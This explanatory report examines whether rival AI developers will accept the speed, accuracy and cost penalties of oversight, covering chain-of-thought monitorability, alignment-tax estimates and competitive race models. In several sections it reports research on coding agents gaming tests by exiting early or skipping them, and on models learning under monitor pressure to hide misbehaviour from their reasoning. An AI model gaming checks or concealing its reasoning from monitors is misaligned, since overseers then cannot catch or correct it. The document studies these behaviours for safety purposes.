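# Willingness of competing AI developers to pay the performance costs of oversight

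## Oversight, its costs, and the choice between paying and reducing them

AI oversight is the practice of people and other AI systems checking what an AI system does, and how it does it, closely enough to correct or stop it when something goes wrong. Some ways of keeping a system open to these checks make it slower, more expensive or less accurate, and the companies that build the most capable systems compete for largely the same customers. Suppose one of these companies must choose which of two versions of a new model to release. Version A scores slightly higher on the usual tests and costs less to run, but the company's engineers can read Version B's reasoning as it works, which gives them a fair chance of noticing when it starts doing something nobody asked for.

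OpenAI built part of its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra with recurrent depth, a design that passes the same text through some of a model's layers several times, so that the model does more of its reasoning without writing it down. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* first reported this. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies finding that such designs can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, at a time when business customers are complaining about their AI bills. OpenAI's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well a monitor can use Astra's written reasoning, compared with earlier models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to critics that he expected this kind of monitoring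 to get harder for reasons that don't depend on the architecture.

The written reasoning is the model's chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers or acts. A model booking a trip might write that the cheapest flight lands after the meeting starts, and then pick another. Developers read this text because the model uses it to produce the next step, which makes it part of the work as well as a report on it. One example of oversight is the monitoring listed in OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which covers everything the model does on a task, including its chain of thought.

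Legibility is the degree to which a person or a weaker model can follow a system's reasoning. A proof that shows each inference is more legible than an equally correct one that gives only the first and last lines.

A process check examines the steps a system took to reach a result, rather than the result alone. If a company tells a coding agent to make failing tests pass, running the tests checks the result, while reading through the agent's steps might reveal that it rewrote the tests. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* makes the same distinction between "output-focused" and "process-focused" verification, and treats much of the alignment problem as how to cope when people can rely less on judging outputs. Process checks matter most when nobody can easily judge the results.

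Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell what a system is doing, including whether it is misbehaving, from its reasoning, actions or internal activity. It differs from legibility, because a chain of thought can be easy to read but leave out the model's actual plan, which the monitor will then miss. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two proxies for monitorability at OpenAI: how well a model can reason without writing anything down, and how far it can control what its chain of thought contains. Base models that predict text better also reason better without writing, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call both proxies imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent.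 If they are right, version B will get harder to build even for a company that wants to build it.

### Three kinds of alignment tax

The oversight cost is whatever speed, accuracy, money or time a developer gives up so that its system can be checked. Researchers also use an older and broader term, alignment tax, for any extra cost of making an AI system aligned (roughly, trying to do what people want). The alignment tax includes the cost of running a second model to monitor the first, which is also an oversight cost, and the cost of paying people to train a model to be more polite, which has little to do with oversight. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

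*Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, describes two extremes. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If alignment destroys all of a system's performance, the only options are an unaligned system and no system. According to the entry, the tax probably falls somewhere in between, and a developer's willingness to pay it matters only in that middle range.

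Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, split the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. One is the performance tax, which is how much worse an aligned model does on a given capability than an unaligned one. Leike prefers to measure it by how much extra computing power the aligned model needs, each time someone uses it, to match the unaligned model's score. If it has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, though by his own definition only three of the four answers are extra, which makes it 30%. This measure is useful because it expresses a vague loss of quality as a specific amount of computing power. It assumes that more computing power can restore the lost quality, and for some losses it may not.

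A development tax is what a company spends on researchers' time, computing power and payments for human feedback to align a model before release. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, was 5% to 20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay that alignment work adds before release. OpenAI spent about nine months on alignment training for GPT-3, and Leike estimated that it could later do a good job in three by reusing code and data. He did not expect the shorter time to last, because training models on tasks that people struggle to evaluate would need new methods.

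In a competitive market, the performance tax matters most. A developer incurs the development tax largely once, and Leike notes that most of it doesn't grow with the size of the model. The performance tax applies to every use, and customers can see it. Those who care about the weakened capability have a reason to move to a rival whose model is about as capable but less aligned. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive, especially for models that customers reach through an API (a connection from their own software), because they can switch so easily. Delay matters nearly as much when rivals release new models every few months.

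The 10% figure is a judgment, not a measurement, and Leike's market evidence is weak. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which were more widely adopted, but Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways. Some alignment also improves a product enough to make up for any lost performance. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, because InstructGPT had been trained to help them. Developers still advertise alignment alongside performance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that Astra scores higher than its predecessor on a test of computer use while taking about 47% less time per task, and that it never went beyond its authorized target in a test where the predecessor did so 48% of the time.

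Readable reasoning is harder to sell. Customers notice when an agent is slow or misbehaves, but those who never open the logs see no benefit from being able to read them. Some buyers, such as a bank that has to account for its decisions, might pay extra. For most, the benefit looks more like insurance, and part of it goes to people who never bought the product.

A loss of performance that could ruin a commercial product can be trivial in a developer's internal research. Leike considers using AI systems for alignment research, where they don't have to compete for customers. If that research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax would raise it only to 11%. He thought a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable there.

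### Paying the tax or reducing it

Christiano distinguished two responses to the alignment tax. One is to make companies and governments willing to pay it and to hold a system back until it is aligned. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax* divides this into persuading individual actors to pay and helping groups coordinate to pay together. The other is to reduce the tax through research, either by improving the methods that people already know how to align until they are competitive, or by finding ways to align methods that are already competitive.

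For the company with two models, paying the cost of oversight means shipping version B and accepting the lost sales, or getting its rivals to ship their own version B at the same time. Reducing the cost means making B as good as A or working out how to read A. A commenter on *AI alignment landscape*, the post in which Christiano shared his 2019 talk, describes part of strategy and policy work as improving the ability to pay. Safety pledges, agreements between companies, and laws are mostly ways to help developers pay, while cheaper monitoring is a way to reduce the cost.

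Accepting the performance loss from oversight and working to reduce it are complementary. A developer that would never accept a 30% loss might readily accept 2%, so each reduction means that less willingness is needed. Reductions also tend to last, because a published technique remains available even if a new chief executive or a bad quarter makes a company less willing to lose sales. But research rarely eliminates the loss entirely, and someone must be willing to fund the research and adopt its results.

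### Where process checks come from

Many process checks descend from two proposals that OpenAI researchers published in 2018 to help people judge answers that are too hard for them to judge unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a scheme in which two AI agents argue in short statements and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each agent gains by attacking the weakest step in the other's case, so the argument narrows to a claim small enough to check. Suppose Alice, one of the agents, states how many prime numbers lie below a billion, which is too many for the judge to count. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and if her total is false, at least one of those counts is false too. Bob, the other agent, names a half with a false count, Alice splits it again, and after about thirty rounds they are arguing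 over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, in which a human splits a hard question into easier ones, gives them to copies of the model and assembles the answers. The model learns to imitate what the whole team produced, and the human starts again with better assistants. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that the two schemes are closely related. Both were early ideas supported by toy experiments. In the debate experiment, an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit stood in for the human, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

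Neither scheme required the finished model to show these steps. A model trained by debate could simply answer, and amplification discarded its subquestions after training, partly because solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than solving it whole. Irving and colleagues did mention that agents could simulate debates while in use to strengthen their answers, and a good deal of later work took up that idea to improve accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) kept the judge's central role, but its references include a 2023 paper on improving "factuality and reasoning" through debate among several models, where the aim is a correct answer and no person needs to follow the argument. *RLSR* (2025), a paper on training a model with rewards it gives itself, cites the amplification paper alongside a method by Simonds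 and Yoshiyama in which models improve by recursively breaking problems down. Later work kept the arguing copies and the delegated subtasks because they raise accuracy, but often dropped the human judge and the steps small enough for that judge to check, since these take time and add nothing to a test score. A developer who wants them back has to retrofit them to a system built without them, which is one source of oversight costs.

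"AI safety via debate" argues that if playing the debate game takes more of a model's capacity than knowing the answer, systems trained this way will be weaker and developers will be less likely to use them. The paper also gives some reasons for hope. Arguing against yourself is a good way to think, so strong models might do it anyway. People also may not want answers that nobody can explain, in which case waiting for explainable ones would give up little of the value, as long as the delay is acceptable. Most AI developers can't decide alone what delay is acceptable because they have competitors. This includes Anthropic, which is run by Dario Amodei, one of the paper's three authors. How much a developer loses by adopting oversight depends on what its competitors release. It remains unclear which developers would accept that loss, how much performance they would give up, and under what conditions.

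## How large the costs are in speed, accuracy and money

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and their OpenAI colleagues introduced the term "monitorability tax" in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. The tax is the performance or computing power a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning monitorable. The researchers were trying to catch reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task.

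### Leaving the chain of thought alone

The researchers first measured how much readable reasoning helps a monitor catch cheating. While OpenAI trained a frontier reasoning model to write code that passes a set of tests, an older and weaker model, GPT-4o, monitored it. Two tricks had spread to nearly every training task: ending the program before all the tests had run, and making the test software skip them. GPT-4o caught 60% of these cases when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs, and 95% when it could also read the chain of thought. Its precision (the share of its alarms that were right) fell only from 81% to 77%. The researchers could check its answers because both tricks are simple enough to find afterwards with a text search. The gap in detection rates could be larger or smaller for subtler cheating.

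Because the monitor worked so well, the researchers asked whether a developer should train against it. They used a less advanced model that was able to edit the tests, though its instructions told it not to. They rewarded one agent for passing the tests and another for passing them without setting off a GPT-4o monitor that read its chain of thought. The agent trained against the monitor wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less. With enough of this training, however, a model can learn to keep misbehaving without revealing it in its reasoning.

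In this experiment, the researchers could see when that began by restoring the original tests and rerunning them. Baker and colleagues note that a developer with such a check for every task could stop training early and keep a more capable and equally safe model. But because developers often have no such check for complicated work, they advise using the chain of thought only for monitoring and not training against the monitor. The tax is then the improvement the developer gives up. Here, training against the monitor clearly helped for roughly the first quarter of the run.

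A developer can also use the monitor as a filter after training, by discarding any answer it flags and having the model try again. This takes more computing power but doesn't reduce the model's capability. If the monitor accepts a share p of attempts, the model needs 1/p attempts on average, so a monitor that accepts half of them doubles the computing power needed. Filtering therefore adds little computation when a model seldom misbehaves, but it is nearly useless when the model usually does. The researchers allowed up to 32 attempts, and by the middle of training, the agent that had never trained against the monitor cheated so often and so openly that it frequently used all 32 without producing an acceptable answer.

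The tax also includes savings that a developer forgoes. Every word of reasoning costs money, so a developer could save by penalizing long chains of thought or switching to a design that does more computing per word, but either change may leave the monitor with less to read. As of early 2025, Baker and colleagues had not found this to be a problem, though they were watching for it. They thought developers might have to accept slightly weaker models or more expensive answers, but did not estimate what either would cost.

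### Smaller models that reason for longer

Nine months later, OpenAI tried to measure the trade-off. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which accompanied the paper *Monitoring Monitorability* by Melody Guan and colleagues, describes 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. Some make one change to a task, such as adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can detect from the model's reasoning that the hint changed its answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires one of certain theorems, and test whether the monitor can identify which one the model used. The rest test whether it can predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The score, called g-mean², is the share of real cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other cases that it correctly leaves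 unflagged. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81, and one that flags everything scores zero.

OpenAI tested how size affects monitorability by training a family of models whose pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) spanned a hundredfold range of computing power. It gave each model the same reinforcement learning on maths, science and coding, ran them at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared models that were equally capable. A small model that reasoned for longer could match a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. Larger models are probably harder to monitor because they do more computing for each word they write, so they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

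What a developer gives up by using the small model depends on how it would otherwise run the large one. Compared with running the large model briefly, the small model uses more computing power for about the same capability. Compared with spending that extra power on letting the large model think longer, it gives up a little capability. OpenAI marks the extra computing power as multipliers on a chart for particular examples, but doesn't offer a general figure. The computing power an answer takes is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the number of words it writes, so if a model a quarter as large has to write six times as much, it uses 50% more computing power. It also takes longer to answer unless it writes six times as fast, and OpenAI left waiting time out of its comparison.

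These results are suggestive at best, because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one was noticeably out of line with the others. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the smaller model might do worse on unfamiliar work. Developers who accept the tax also don't get the same protection everywhere. OpenAI's models were generally easy to monitor, but monitorability was very low on one test of whether reasoning about flattering the user is visible.

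The monitor has running costs too. OpenAI found that larger monitors generally did better, and that reasoning models monitored better when they reasoned for longer, so a developer can nearly always get a little more oversight by using a little more computing power. Baker and colleagues had earlier found that the small, cheap GPT-4o-mini caught some cheating, but far less than GPT-4o.

Measuring how monitorable a model is also takes some computing. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes running each problem 30 times with the added hint or other change and 30 times without it. Even then, an apparent drop in monitorability during one large training run turned out to be noise. The experiments in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) took about 5,000 hours on advanced AI chips, which the paper lists as a limitation.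 That is a lot for a university group but almost nothing for a frontier developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, which could do the same work in about ten seconds.

### The legibility tax, and a cost below zero

An earlier experiment gave a clearer figure for a related cost, the legibility tax, which is the accuracy a model loses when a developer trains it to produce solutions that others can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) set up a game between two models from the GPT-4 family. A large model, the prover, solved grade-school maths problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored how convincing the solutions were. In one typical run the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size.

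In each round of the game, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then trains with a prompt telling it to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover is rewarded most for solutions that are correct and convincing, and a sneaky one for solutions that are wrong and convincing. The next verifier trains on examples from both, including incorrect solutions that fooled the previous verifier, and becomes harder to fool. Ideally, the helpful prover ends up always giving a correct solution that the verifier accepts (completeness), and no prover of the same kind can get an incorrect one past it (soundness). Neural networks achieve neither perfectly, so the researchers looked for improvement instead.

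For comparison, OpenAI trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became the most accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several different ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, got slower and made more mistakes. With the prover from the game, they did as well as with the model before training. That prover was also much more accurate than the starting model, though OpenAI put the improvement at half of what training for correctness alone achieved. To use invented numbers, if training for correctness alone raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, the game would raise it to 70%.

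Losing half the improvement would be a serious drawback for a commercial model. But the experiment covered only one fairly easy set of problems, and Kirchner and colleagues thought their estimate might be too pessimistic because the model's working also had to serve as its explanation. They suggested using two models, one to solve the problem and another to write out the solution clearly, so that the first wouldn't have to keep its working readable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) takes up this idea, using a separate "translator" model to rewrite a finished solution in a form that others can check.

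Checking the steps of a model's reasoning sometimes makes the model more accurate. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, compared feedback on every step of a maths solution with feedback on the final answer alone, and step-by-step feedback gave better results. In Leike's terms, the performance tax was negative. The method still has a development tax because it costs money to have people judge the steps, and Kirchner and colleagues call this kind of supervision expensive.

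This may not hold everywhere. Baker and colleagues reviewed several such comparisons and concluded that feedback on steps may or may not make a model more capable than feedback on results alone. Maths is also unusually well suited to feedback on steps, because a wrong step is usually wrong for a reason that someone can identify. Rewarding a model for how its steps look also puts pressure on its chain of thought, so a developer could gain accuracy but make the reasoning somewhat harder to monitor. Baker and colleagues suggest applying such feedback to only part of the reasoning, but they did not test this.

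### From computing power to months

Percentages of computing power mean little to a company that mostly worries about falling behind. One way to convert them is to ask how long a developer has to wait for its growing supply of chips to cover the extra cost:

delay in years = log(1 + extra computing power) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing power used to run models) that it covers. If monitoring added 20% to all of a developer's compute, the developer would be delayed by the time its compute takes to grow by 20%. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the developer's compute grew at that rate, the delay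 would be log(1.2) ÷ log(2.5), or about 0.2 years (2.4 months). The table gives the delay in months for other compute increases and growth rates.

| Extra computing power | 2.5-fold growth a year | 3-fold growth | 4-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 9.1 | 7.6 | 6.0 |

A developer that always spends an extra 20% on monitoring stays 2.4 months behind where it would otherwise have been, rather than falling further behind each year, as long as its computing power keeps growing at the same rate.

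The true delay is probably shorter, partly because OpenAI's 20% applies only to the inference it monitors, which excludes pretraining and much other research. If monitoring covered half of a developer's computing, the overall overhead would be 10%. The growth rate, which describes new chips sold worldwide, is also too low for the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's own computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. With a 10% overhead and fourfold annual growth, the delay is about 25 days. Finally, the formula assumes that only computing power limits the pace. Developers also wait for data, good ideas and people to carry them out, and more chips don't shorten all of those waits.

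Other factors could make the delay longer. The formula ignores the time engineers spend building a monitoring system, and any work that stops while they build it. Slower growth would also turn the same percentage cost into a longer delay. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can't outgrow the rest of the industry for many more years, because they would end up using most of the world's AI chips. If their growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, a 20% cost would delay them by more than five months.

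A delay of 2.4 months could easily change the order among the leading closed models, but it wouldn't let the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) catch up with them. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity.

A developer could lose far more by giving up a more efficient design than by monitoring its models. Kahn cited savings for designs like Astra's that imply an ordinary model would need two to ten times as much computing power to match them. If those savings held for a whole frontier model and everything its developer does with it, which is very uncertain, giving them up would delay the developer by nine months to two and a half years. A company that would accept monitoring without much complaint might well refuse to give up the design.

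The delay is shorter for customers, because prices fall faster than computing power grows. According to Epoch AI, the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a customer paying 20% more because of oversight would wait between ten days and a month for the old price to return.

### Chatbots, coding agents and research models

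Someone using a chatbot has to wait for each answer, so speed is the loss they are most likely to notice. A smaller model that writes six times as much before answering could be too slow for conversation, even if its answers were just as good. Users are less likely to notice a higher running cost, because many pay a flat subscription or nothing, and the developer absorbs the difference. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company does not plan to pass the cost of its safety monitoring directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. A small loss of accuracy on hard maths hardly matters to users with simpler requests, such as a recipe.

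For a coding agent, price matters much more. It can work for hours unattended, and someone running many of them may pay for every word they write. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a developer whose 100 agents ran up $1.3 million in a month, or about $300,000 with a cheaper setup. If OpenAI raised its prices by 20% to pay for oversight, the developer would owe another $260,000 a month, or $60,000 with the cheaper setup, which is a strong reason to compare suppliers.

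Small losses of accuracy also build up over a long task. Suppose a job takes 50 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes about 61% of such jobs, while one that gets 98% right finishes only 36%. The difference is usually smaller in practice because real agents notice and fix many of their mistakes, but a buyer might still care about a single percentage point. Delay depends on whether the agent has to wait for the monitor. If the monitor takes two seconds to approve each action, a task of 300 actions takes ten minutes longer. A monitor that reads along without holding up the agent adds almost no delay.

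The buyer of a coding agent also has more to gain from oversight than most chatbot users do. An agent that edits the tests until they pass will score very well on a benchmark (a standard test of ability) that only counts passes, but the customer will be left with broken software. Some of the performance that such an agent seems to lose under monitoring is passes it got by editing the tests.

A model that a developer uses for its own research takes up computing power that could have gone to other experiments. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training. Delays are often tolerable, since researchers can leave a job running overnight. The added cost may be tolerable too while use is growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month, and at that rate a 20% surcharge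 equals about eight days of growth.

Accuracy is the more serious loss here, because a research model helps to build its successor. If it is a little worse at choosing experiments, the next model will be slightly later or weaker, and so less useful for building the one after that. The delay could therefore grow with each new model. Leike's tolerance for a high performance tax in alignment research doesn't apply to a model that a developer uses to get ahead of its rivals.

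## How competition shapes a developer's decision

A developer that keeps an oversight feature, such as reasoning its engineers can read, may lose customers to a rival that drops it, but it also gets something in return. If the developer cares only about its own profit, it keeps the feature when

b + F > s × c

The right side is the market share the developer loses by keeping the feature, where c is the quality lost, in percent, and s is the market share lost for each 1% that the developer's model falls behind a rival's. On the left side, b is the private benefit of oversight, or what the feature is worth to the developer, and F is the expected penalty for dropping the feature, which is the size of the penalty times the chance of incurring it. Both b and F are in points of market share so that the two sides can be compared.

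### Two firms and one feature

Suppose two firms with equally good models evenly split a market of 100 points, and each 1% gap in quality moves 2 points to the firm with the better model. An oversight feature lowers a model's quality by 5% but is worth 6 points to each firm that keeps it. If both firms keep it, each gets 50 + 6 = 56. If only one drops it, that firm takes 10 points from its rival and gets 60, while the rival gets 40 + 6 = 46. If both drop it, each gets 50.

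| Firm's choice | Rival's choice | Feature costs 5% | Feature costs 2% | Feature costs 5%, penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Keep | Drop | 46 | 52 | 46 |
| Drop | Keep | 60 | 54 | 55 |
| Drop | Drop | 50 | 50 | 45 |

At a performance cost of 5%, a firm gains 4 points by dropping the feature, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore drop it and get 50 each, when they would have got 56 each by keeping it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At a cost of 2%, a firm does better by keeping the feature, whatever its rival does. The cost above which a firm does better by dropping it is b ÷ s, or 3%.

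An expected penalty of 5 points raises the threshold to (6 + 5) ÷ 2 = 5.5%, so the developer would keep the feature despite its 5% performance loss. The penalty could be a 10% chance of losing 50 points or a 50% chance of losing 10, and it could come from a law, a contract or an agreement between the firms. Research that reduced the performance loss to below 3% would also lead the developer to keep the feature, without enforcement.

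The example assumes that customers spend the same total amount however good the models are, but they might buy less from everyone if all the models were worse. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike notes that even a company with no competitors has a reason to avoid a high alignment tax, because a weaker model is worth less to its customers. If both firms kept the feature and each lost 1 point of sales for every 1% of quality, a 6% loss of quality would leave them no better off than if both had dropped it. If the loss were larger, they wouldn't want an agreement to keep the feature, even if someone else enforced it for free.

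### How readily customers switch

Leike's worry that a 10% tax could be prohibitive amounts to a guess that s is large. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied how businesses use models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service and through OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. The leading model usually stayed first for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led on OpenRouter at some point in 2025.

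Most customers did not leave their developer at the first sign of something better. New models in Anthropic's Sonnet family mainly took business from older Sonnet models. In any given month, more than half of firms used a single model, and most of the others gave over 90% of their work to one. Models that anyone can download cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured intelligence, yet consistently had less than 30% of usage.

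Demirer and colleagues also estimated how usage responds to price by comparing companies that host the same model. A 10% higher price was associated with a fall in usage of slightly more than 10%. This suggests that a developer that passed a 10% tax on to its customers as a higher price would lose about a tenth of its usage in the short run. That is a substantial loss, but not obviously large enough to stop a developer from accepting the tax. However, the estimate is preliminary, and Leike was thinking of the long run. Customers may also react differently to lower quality than to a higher price.

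The value of s also depends on what customers do with the model. In the study, programmers used models close to the frontier, while people translating or role-playing mostly used much weaker ones. A developer of coding agents therefore probably has more to lose from a small drop in quality. This is a problem because an unsupervised coding agent can do more damage than an unsupervised translation model.

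### What the developer gains, and what everyone else gains

The most immediate benefit of readable reasoning is easier debugging. An engineer whose model keeps failing at one step of a task can read its reasoning and might see that it isn't writing enough to work through that step. Without the reasoning, the engineer has to guess which changes to the instructions will help. Customers who build software on a model also need to debug it, and some will choose a model that shows its reasoning over a slightly better one that doesn't. A developer that reads the reasoning but hides it from customers gets the easier debugging without the extra sales.

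Catching reward hacking is also worth money. Each case a developer misses in training can reward the model for cheating, and customers may later pay for work that only looks finished. OpenAI's monitor caught far more reward hacking when it could read the chain of thought.

The rest of b comes from the incidents that oversight prevents. A company whose agent deletes a customer's records may have to pay compensation and may lose other customers who hear about it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, group the usual commercial reasons for making safe products into market forces, liability and regulation. They think all three are weaker for AI than in most industries, partly because customers, regulators and even the developers have trouble measuring how safe a system is. Drug companies also race to get products to market, but they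 don't cut safety to the same extent. According to the paper, the most plausible explanation is that these companies already bear more of the cost of failure.

Competition can increase this part of b. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's own reputation suffers. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take business from the others, so the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximize their combined profit. The model's supplier may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of preventing accidents. Most frontier developers are in the supplier's position, at least when they sell to other businesses.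 The analysis covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce, and excludes catastrophes.

Much of the benefit of oversight goes to people who have no dealings with the developer. If monitoring stops an agent from breaking into a hospital's computers, the patients benefit without paying for it. If a developer reads its model's reasoning and publishes a warning about a new kind of deception, its rivals can use the warning too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls harm to third parties a typical market failure, since the cost of developing a product doesn't include its full cost to society. A developer pays for oversight that prevents such harm but can't charge most of those who benefit.

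Liability makes a developer pay for some of the harm its models cause, but the developer can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and its developer could pay at most $10 billion before going bankrupt. The expected damage is $100 million, but the developer has a financial reason to count only $10 million of it.

Making a developer pay for all the harm its product causes could make it too cautious, because it doesn't receive all the product's benefits. According to *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a company with no competitors releases an AI system at the best time for society if its share of the harm equals its share of the total benefit, which is its profit plus the benefit to consumers. If consumers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, the company should pay for a quarter of the harm. Even then, competition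 can lead two firms to release their systems too early.

When the only developer in the example that keeps oversight loses 10 points of market share, its rival gains them, so society loses only the usefulness of a slightly better model. A firm deciding by its own profit therefore counts a loss that is partly a transfer to its rival, and leaves out most of the benefit of oversight.

A company need not consider only profit. Askell and colleagues treat that as a worst case, since the people who run companies often care about the effects of their products, and warn that assuming companies care only about profit can be self-fulfilling. Suppose the feature were worth 30 points to everyone else. A firm that gave those points 14% of the weight it gives its own would add 4.2 to b and keep the feature at a 5% loss of performance.

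### More rivals and narrower leads

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety, wins the race. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

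A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures enmity between teams. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of an equally safe rival is worth e times the safety level. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

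safety = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if the answer is more than 1. If μ and e are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to zero with two teams and to 60% with five. A larger μ also helps, because when skill matters more, a team gains less by skimping on safety.

This race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams and μ and e still at 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's capability is public. In the public case, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to full safety. The leader therefore takes large risks when its rival is close and no risk once its lead reaches e.

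Whether a real developer can use a lead this way depends on how customers choose between models. If they all choose the best one, a firm that is 8% ahead can give up 5% of performance and lose no customers. If each 1% of performance shifts 2 points of market share, as in the two-firm example, the same firm loses 10 points despite its lead.

The assumption of a single prize fits today's market poorly. Several developers sell models at once, the leader often changes, and many customers are content with models well below the frontier. Askell and colleagues note that AI development could be a race to stay ahead with no finish line, and that coming second can be an advantage because a follower can learn from the leader's research. The assumption makes more sense if one company could use its AI to improve the next version so quickly that no competitor ever caught up.

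*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that race to be first, each dividing limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms increases both their combined speed and the risk that the winning system is catastrophic. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though the expected value of winning is negative. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

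In the same analysis, if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals slow down too. This doesn't happen in the two-firm example, where a rival gains the same 4 points by dropping the feature whatever the other firm does. A public promise to accept the performance loss from oversight may therefore influence rivals when they fear a shared catastrophe, but not when they are only competing for customers.

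### When cheaper computing makes systems less safe

Developers buy much of their progress in the form of computing power, and they can spend it on performance or on safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what happens when its price changes. Their firms choose how much to buy and how to divide it, according to two formulas:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

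safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

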